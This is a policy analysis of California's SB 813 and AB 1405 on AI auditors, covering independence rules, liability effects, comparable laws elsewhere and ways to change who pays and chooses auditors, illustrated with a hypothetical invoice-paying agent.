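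After an audit, the auditor must give the audited company a signed report with the scope, the results, the evidence for them and, where appropriate, ways to correct each deficiency. The report must also list important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, a requirement similar to the scope declaration in Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol. But the report goes to the vendor, and AB 1405 does not require the vendor to show it to the manufacturer.

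AB 1405 restricts several kinds of conflict:

- The auditor may not have a financial, business or employment relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, although a reasonable fee is allowed.
- It may not evaluate controls that it materially designed, built or operated for the audited company.
- Its staff may not seek or accept a job with the company while they take part in the audit.
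- It may not assign anyone who had material responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit in the previous 12 months.

An earlier version of the law would also have barred auditors from joining the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law lets them accept a job there as soon as their part in the audit ends, so an auditor who hopes to work for the company still has a reason to please it.

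Licensed accountants can satisfy the report and independence rules by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has broken the law, it must notify the California Board of Accountancy, which then investigates. For other auditors, the agency may investigate complaints itself, remove the auditor and refer the case to the Attorney General. It must first give the auditor written notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

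Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do. Auditors must also keep the evidence behind their results for at least ten years. These records would help settle a dispute like the one over Delve.

### Whether either law makes an audit compulsory

SB 813 states that it does not require anyone who develops, deploys or operates an AI system to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. The office of the bill's author, Sen. Jerry McNerney, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". AB 1405 regulates people who perform audits but does not require any company to buy one. News reports gave opposite impressions of the laws. The headline of CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* suggests that companies must now be audited, while de Boer's *California Just Passed Two Major AI Laws* says that the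 laws "Don't Ban or Audit a Single Model Yet".

The registration requirement is also limited to a "covered AI audit", which assesses controls, processes or systems that are "necessary for compliance with state law". Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* omits this limit when it says that AB 1405 prohibits unregistered people from conducting "an AI audit".

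California's 2025 law on advanced AI, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. An audit of whether a developer follows its framework would be covered. If the manufacturer hires a security firm to send forged invoices to its agent, the test is probably not covered, because its purpose is to prevent theft rather than to show compliance with a California law. Most SOC 2 examinations and AIUC-1 tests are probably not covered either, so an unregistered firm could keep selling all of these services.

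Both laws' definition of AI includes agents because it covers systems with varying autonomy whose outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. A covered audit can also examine deployers. Infrastructure providers have no separate role, and a cloud company's controls would be relevant only if an AI system needed them to comply with state law. Neither law gives an auditor a right to the cloud company's logs or the model provider's test results, so the auditor of an assembled agent would still depend on contracts and goodwill to get them.

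### What a verified company gains in court

The legal benefit of an audit under SB 813 is small. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". An earlier version might have protected developers of certified models from liability, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*.

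Suppose an IVO audits the invoice agent in March and the agent pays a thief in May. The vendor could present the audit as evidence that it took reasonable care. The manufacturer could reply that the auditor never tested the agent against hidden text, or that the vendor ignored a deficiency in the report. An audit could therefore hurt a vendor that does not act on it. This helps buyers once an audit exists, but it may discourage a vendor with known weaknesses from commissioning one.

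The earlier version would have given vendors a stronger reason to seek certification. But if certification had protected the vendor even when the auditor missed an obvious flaw, the manufacturer would have borne the loss, and the vendor would have had good reason to look for a lenient certifier.

### Other states and Congress

In July 2026, Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires a small group of companies, the major developers of advanced models, to undergo an independent audit every year (Fox-Sowell, 2026, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*). According to the Transparency Coalition, the Act also sets rules on auditor access, record retention and publication of results. It may cover the model provider behind the invoice agent, but is unlikely to cover the vendor or the manufacturer.

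The Illinois and California laws could work together, because a developer that needs an audit in Illinois could choose an IVO that California has designated. Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a state commission to recommend legislation on licensing auditors, and lawmakers may consider a bill in early 2027.

At the federal level, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in June, with a section on audits by IVOs. Cybersecurity Dive reports that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to retain a licensed IVO, and that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would certify IVOs. IAPP's *A view from DC* instead describes them as "state-licensed", and says they would conduct audits twice a year and receive a liability shield.

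A liability shield for auditors might persuade more firms to enter a risky new profession, but it would also give them less reason to avoid carelessly approving dangerous systems. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that developers could face civil penalties under the draft and that the audit section would expire after three years.

The draft would also override, for three years, state laws that specifically regulate AI model development, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Its effect on California's two laws is uncertain because they regulate auditors rather than model development. Nobody has formally introduced the draft, and a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027.

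Senator Mark Warner took a different approach in July with the Secure AI Development Act, which would set up a framework for testing advanced models before deployment (Tech Policy Press, *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). A bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would not require evaluators to have a licence. New evaluators could therefore start work quickly, but a developer might choose one with little experience. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the bill weaker than the main proposal before Congress. Anthropic promised to rewrite wording in the bill that would have overridden some state laws.

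On 7 December, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who also wrote AB 1405, introduced a stricter proposal, the ASSURE Act. According to her office's summary, the state would assign evaluators to work inside developers that spend over $100 million a year on research and development of advanced AI. Developers would also have to assess catastrophic risk before using a new model internally. Newsweek reports that the state's Office of Emergency Services could order a developer to suspend a model's training, use or release.

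METR's team at Anthropic works in a similar position, but Anthropic invited it and can end its access. Under the ASSURE Act, a developer could not replace a critical evaluator by inviting another. The summary does not specify who would pay the evaluators or how the state would recruit them.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

The UK government considered licensing before California acted and decided to move slowly. Its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) weighed three ways to improve the quality of assurance: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use and accrediting the companies that employ them. Accreditation requires an agreed standard to check a company against, and many AI standards are still immature. The government therefore chose to prepare for professional certification first, through a group of experts that would develop a code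 of ethics and describe the necessary skills.

Certifying individual testers would let a small firm prove its competence without the paperwork of a large one. But a certified tester can still work for a company that pressures staff to finish quickly, so certification does less than company accreditation to address conflicts of interest. An accreditor can examine how the company handles complaints, fees and client relationships.

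The EU starts with the product, requiring the provider of a high-risk AI system to complete a conformity assessment before selling it. The assessment checks whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements. In most of the Act's listed high-risk areas, such as employment and education, the provider does this assessment itself. Outside assessment is mainly for certain biometric systems and for AI in products that already need it, such as many medical devices. A vendor of an agent that ranks job applicants would therefore have legal duties but no compulsory outside audit. The invoice agent would probably not need a conformity assessment.

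Where EU law requires an outside assessor, the provider uses a "notified body", an organisation that a national authority has checked for competence and independence. The authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its approval. Approval is strict, but in most cases the provider can choose any suitable notified body and pays for the work. A substantial modification to the system requires a new assessment. California's laws contain no such rule, although a change of model can make an earlier test of an agent nearly worthless.

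After the postponement, high-risk duties apply from December 2027 to systems in the listed areas and from August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, belongs to a separate, voluntary system. National accreditation bodies can use it to check the companies that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. These certificates do not replace a conformity assessment.

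### Changing who chooses and pays

California, the EU and most voluntary schemes let the audited company hire its own auditor. An independent verification organization (IVO) that accepted a vendor's fee under SB 813 would score at most 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. In an appendix to *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues discuss how auditors are paid. The main alternatives change who pays the auditor, who chooses it or how long it works for the company.

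| Change | How it could work for the invoice agent | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | Vendors pay into a common fund, which pays the auditors | Large contributors may influence the fund |
| Assignment | A regulator or group of buyers picks the vendor's auditor | Whoever assigns auditors may choose badly or have favourites |
| Rotation | The vendor must change auditors every three years | A new auditor has to learn the system, and there may be few to choose from |
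| Public funding | The state pays for the audit from taxes | Budgets can fall, and politicians may apply pressure |

Pooled funding would achieve little if the vendor still chose the auditor, because the vendor would still decide which auditor the fund paid. It is more useful when auditors are assigned to vendors. The best evidence for this combination comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each industrial plant normally chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 of these plants. Under the normal arrangement, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were often higher.

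For about half the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on accuracy. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable report.

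The experiment changed several conditions at once, so it cannot show how much assignment alone achieved. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than an agent's security. But a regulator could copy the method by having a second laboratory repeat a sample of each auditor's attacks on the same version of the agent. An auditor that falsely reported that the agent had withstood an attack would then risk being caught.

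Rotation reduces the future income that an auditor puts at risk by criticising a client. If an audit of the invoice agent costs $50,000 a year, an auditor that expects to keep the vendor for another ten years has $500,000 to lose. With a three-year limit, it has at most $150,000 to lose, and in the final year it has no future fees from that vendor to protect. In financial auditing, the United States already requires the partner who leads a public company's audit to change every five years, and EU law generally makes such companies change audit firms after ten. Even with rotation, an auditor could still try to attract other clients with a reputation for leniency.

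Paying auditors with public money means they don't depend on fees from the companies they audit, and it suits a small number of important systems. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, Stan reports, and the Commission can use such experts to evaluate general-purpose models. Publicly funding audits of ordinary business agents would be harder. A thousand audits a year at $50,000 each would cost $50 million. By comparison, the agency estimated that administering an earlier version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

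### The case for a common minimum

Supporters of registration compare it with financial auditing. According to Citizen Portal, a co-founder of the Transparency Coalition told a California committee that businesses "would not work without audited financial statements". Investors can rely on a company's accounts partly because they do not have to investigate every accountant.

A registry would similarly let the manufacturer confirm that an auditor exists, read its procedures and see whether the state still lists it. A complaints system can also combine evidence that no single buyer has. In a case like Delve's, complaints from ten customers might lead the state to examine the auditor's files.

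This advantage depends on people complaining. AB 1405 lets the agency investigate after it receives a report of a violation, but does not require it to inspect a regular sample of audits, the way accountants' peer reviewers do. Most buyers never see enough of an audit to recognise misconduct, so the agency would be more likely to catch a careless auditor if it also reviewed some audit reports at random.

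Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported both California laws and called for mandatory national requirements based on what models can do. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because it feared California would create a separate system while national and international standards were still developing. SB 813 is meant to limit duplication, but a company that sells agents in many places may still have to follow several sets of rules.

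### Scarce auditors, capture and false confidence

A state can raise standards for auditors only if enough people can meet them. *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a UK government study, counted 524 companies that supplied AI assurance in the country, of which only 84 specialised in it. Probably even fewer can attack a complete agent and judge the result. Accounting firms have many more staff, but experience with access controls and sampling does not qualify someone to test an agent for prompt injection.

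Strict entry rules could make the shortage worse. If 15 organisations qualified and each could audit 20 agents a year, they could serve 300 vendors with one agent each. If 1,000 such vendors wanted an audit, most would have to wait or do without, or auditors would face pressure to do less work on each one. Registration fees could also exclude small specialists. If the state recovered $5 million a year equally from 50 auditors, each would pay $100,000, compared with $10,000 each if there were 500.

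The industry may also gain too much influence over the rules, known as regulatory capture. Engineers from AI companies will sit in SB 813's working groups, and existing auditors will advise the agency. Standards written without their expertise might be useless, but a developer may prefer tests that its own products pass, and an established auditor may support expensive requirements that keep out competitors. Publishing each group's proposals and objections would help outsiders see whether the final criteria favoured the people who wrote them.

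The most basic objection is that the state may approve auditors before anyone knows how to audit well. The California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that AB 1405 was premature because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. It warned that a registry without them would encourage "inconsistent or questionable audit quality", according to Citizen Portal. The Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, but researchers report the same technical difficulty. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey of state, federal and industry proposals, says it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know.

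SB 813 requires the agency to state that it does not endorse AI systems, and AB 1405 requires it to state that it does not endorse auditors. But AB 1405 also requires auditors to display their registration numbers in every advertisement for covered audits. A buyer who sees the number might assume that the state has tested the auditor, when the auditor has only filed information and paid a fee. The buyer might also overlook that the audit checked compliance with a particular law and did not test the AI system with a forged invoice.

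The agency could reduce this problem for IVOs by giving every applicant the same invoice agent with planted flaws to find. SB 813 allows such a test because it lets the agency decide how applicants must demonstrate their competence. The agency would have to change the flaws regularly, or applicants would learn to find those and little else.
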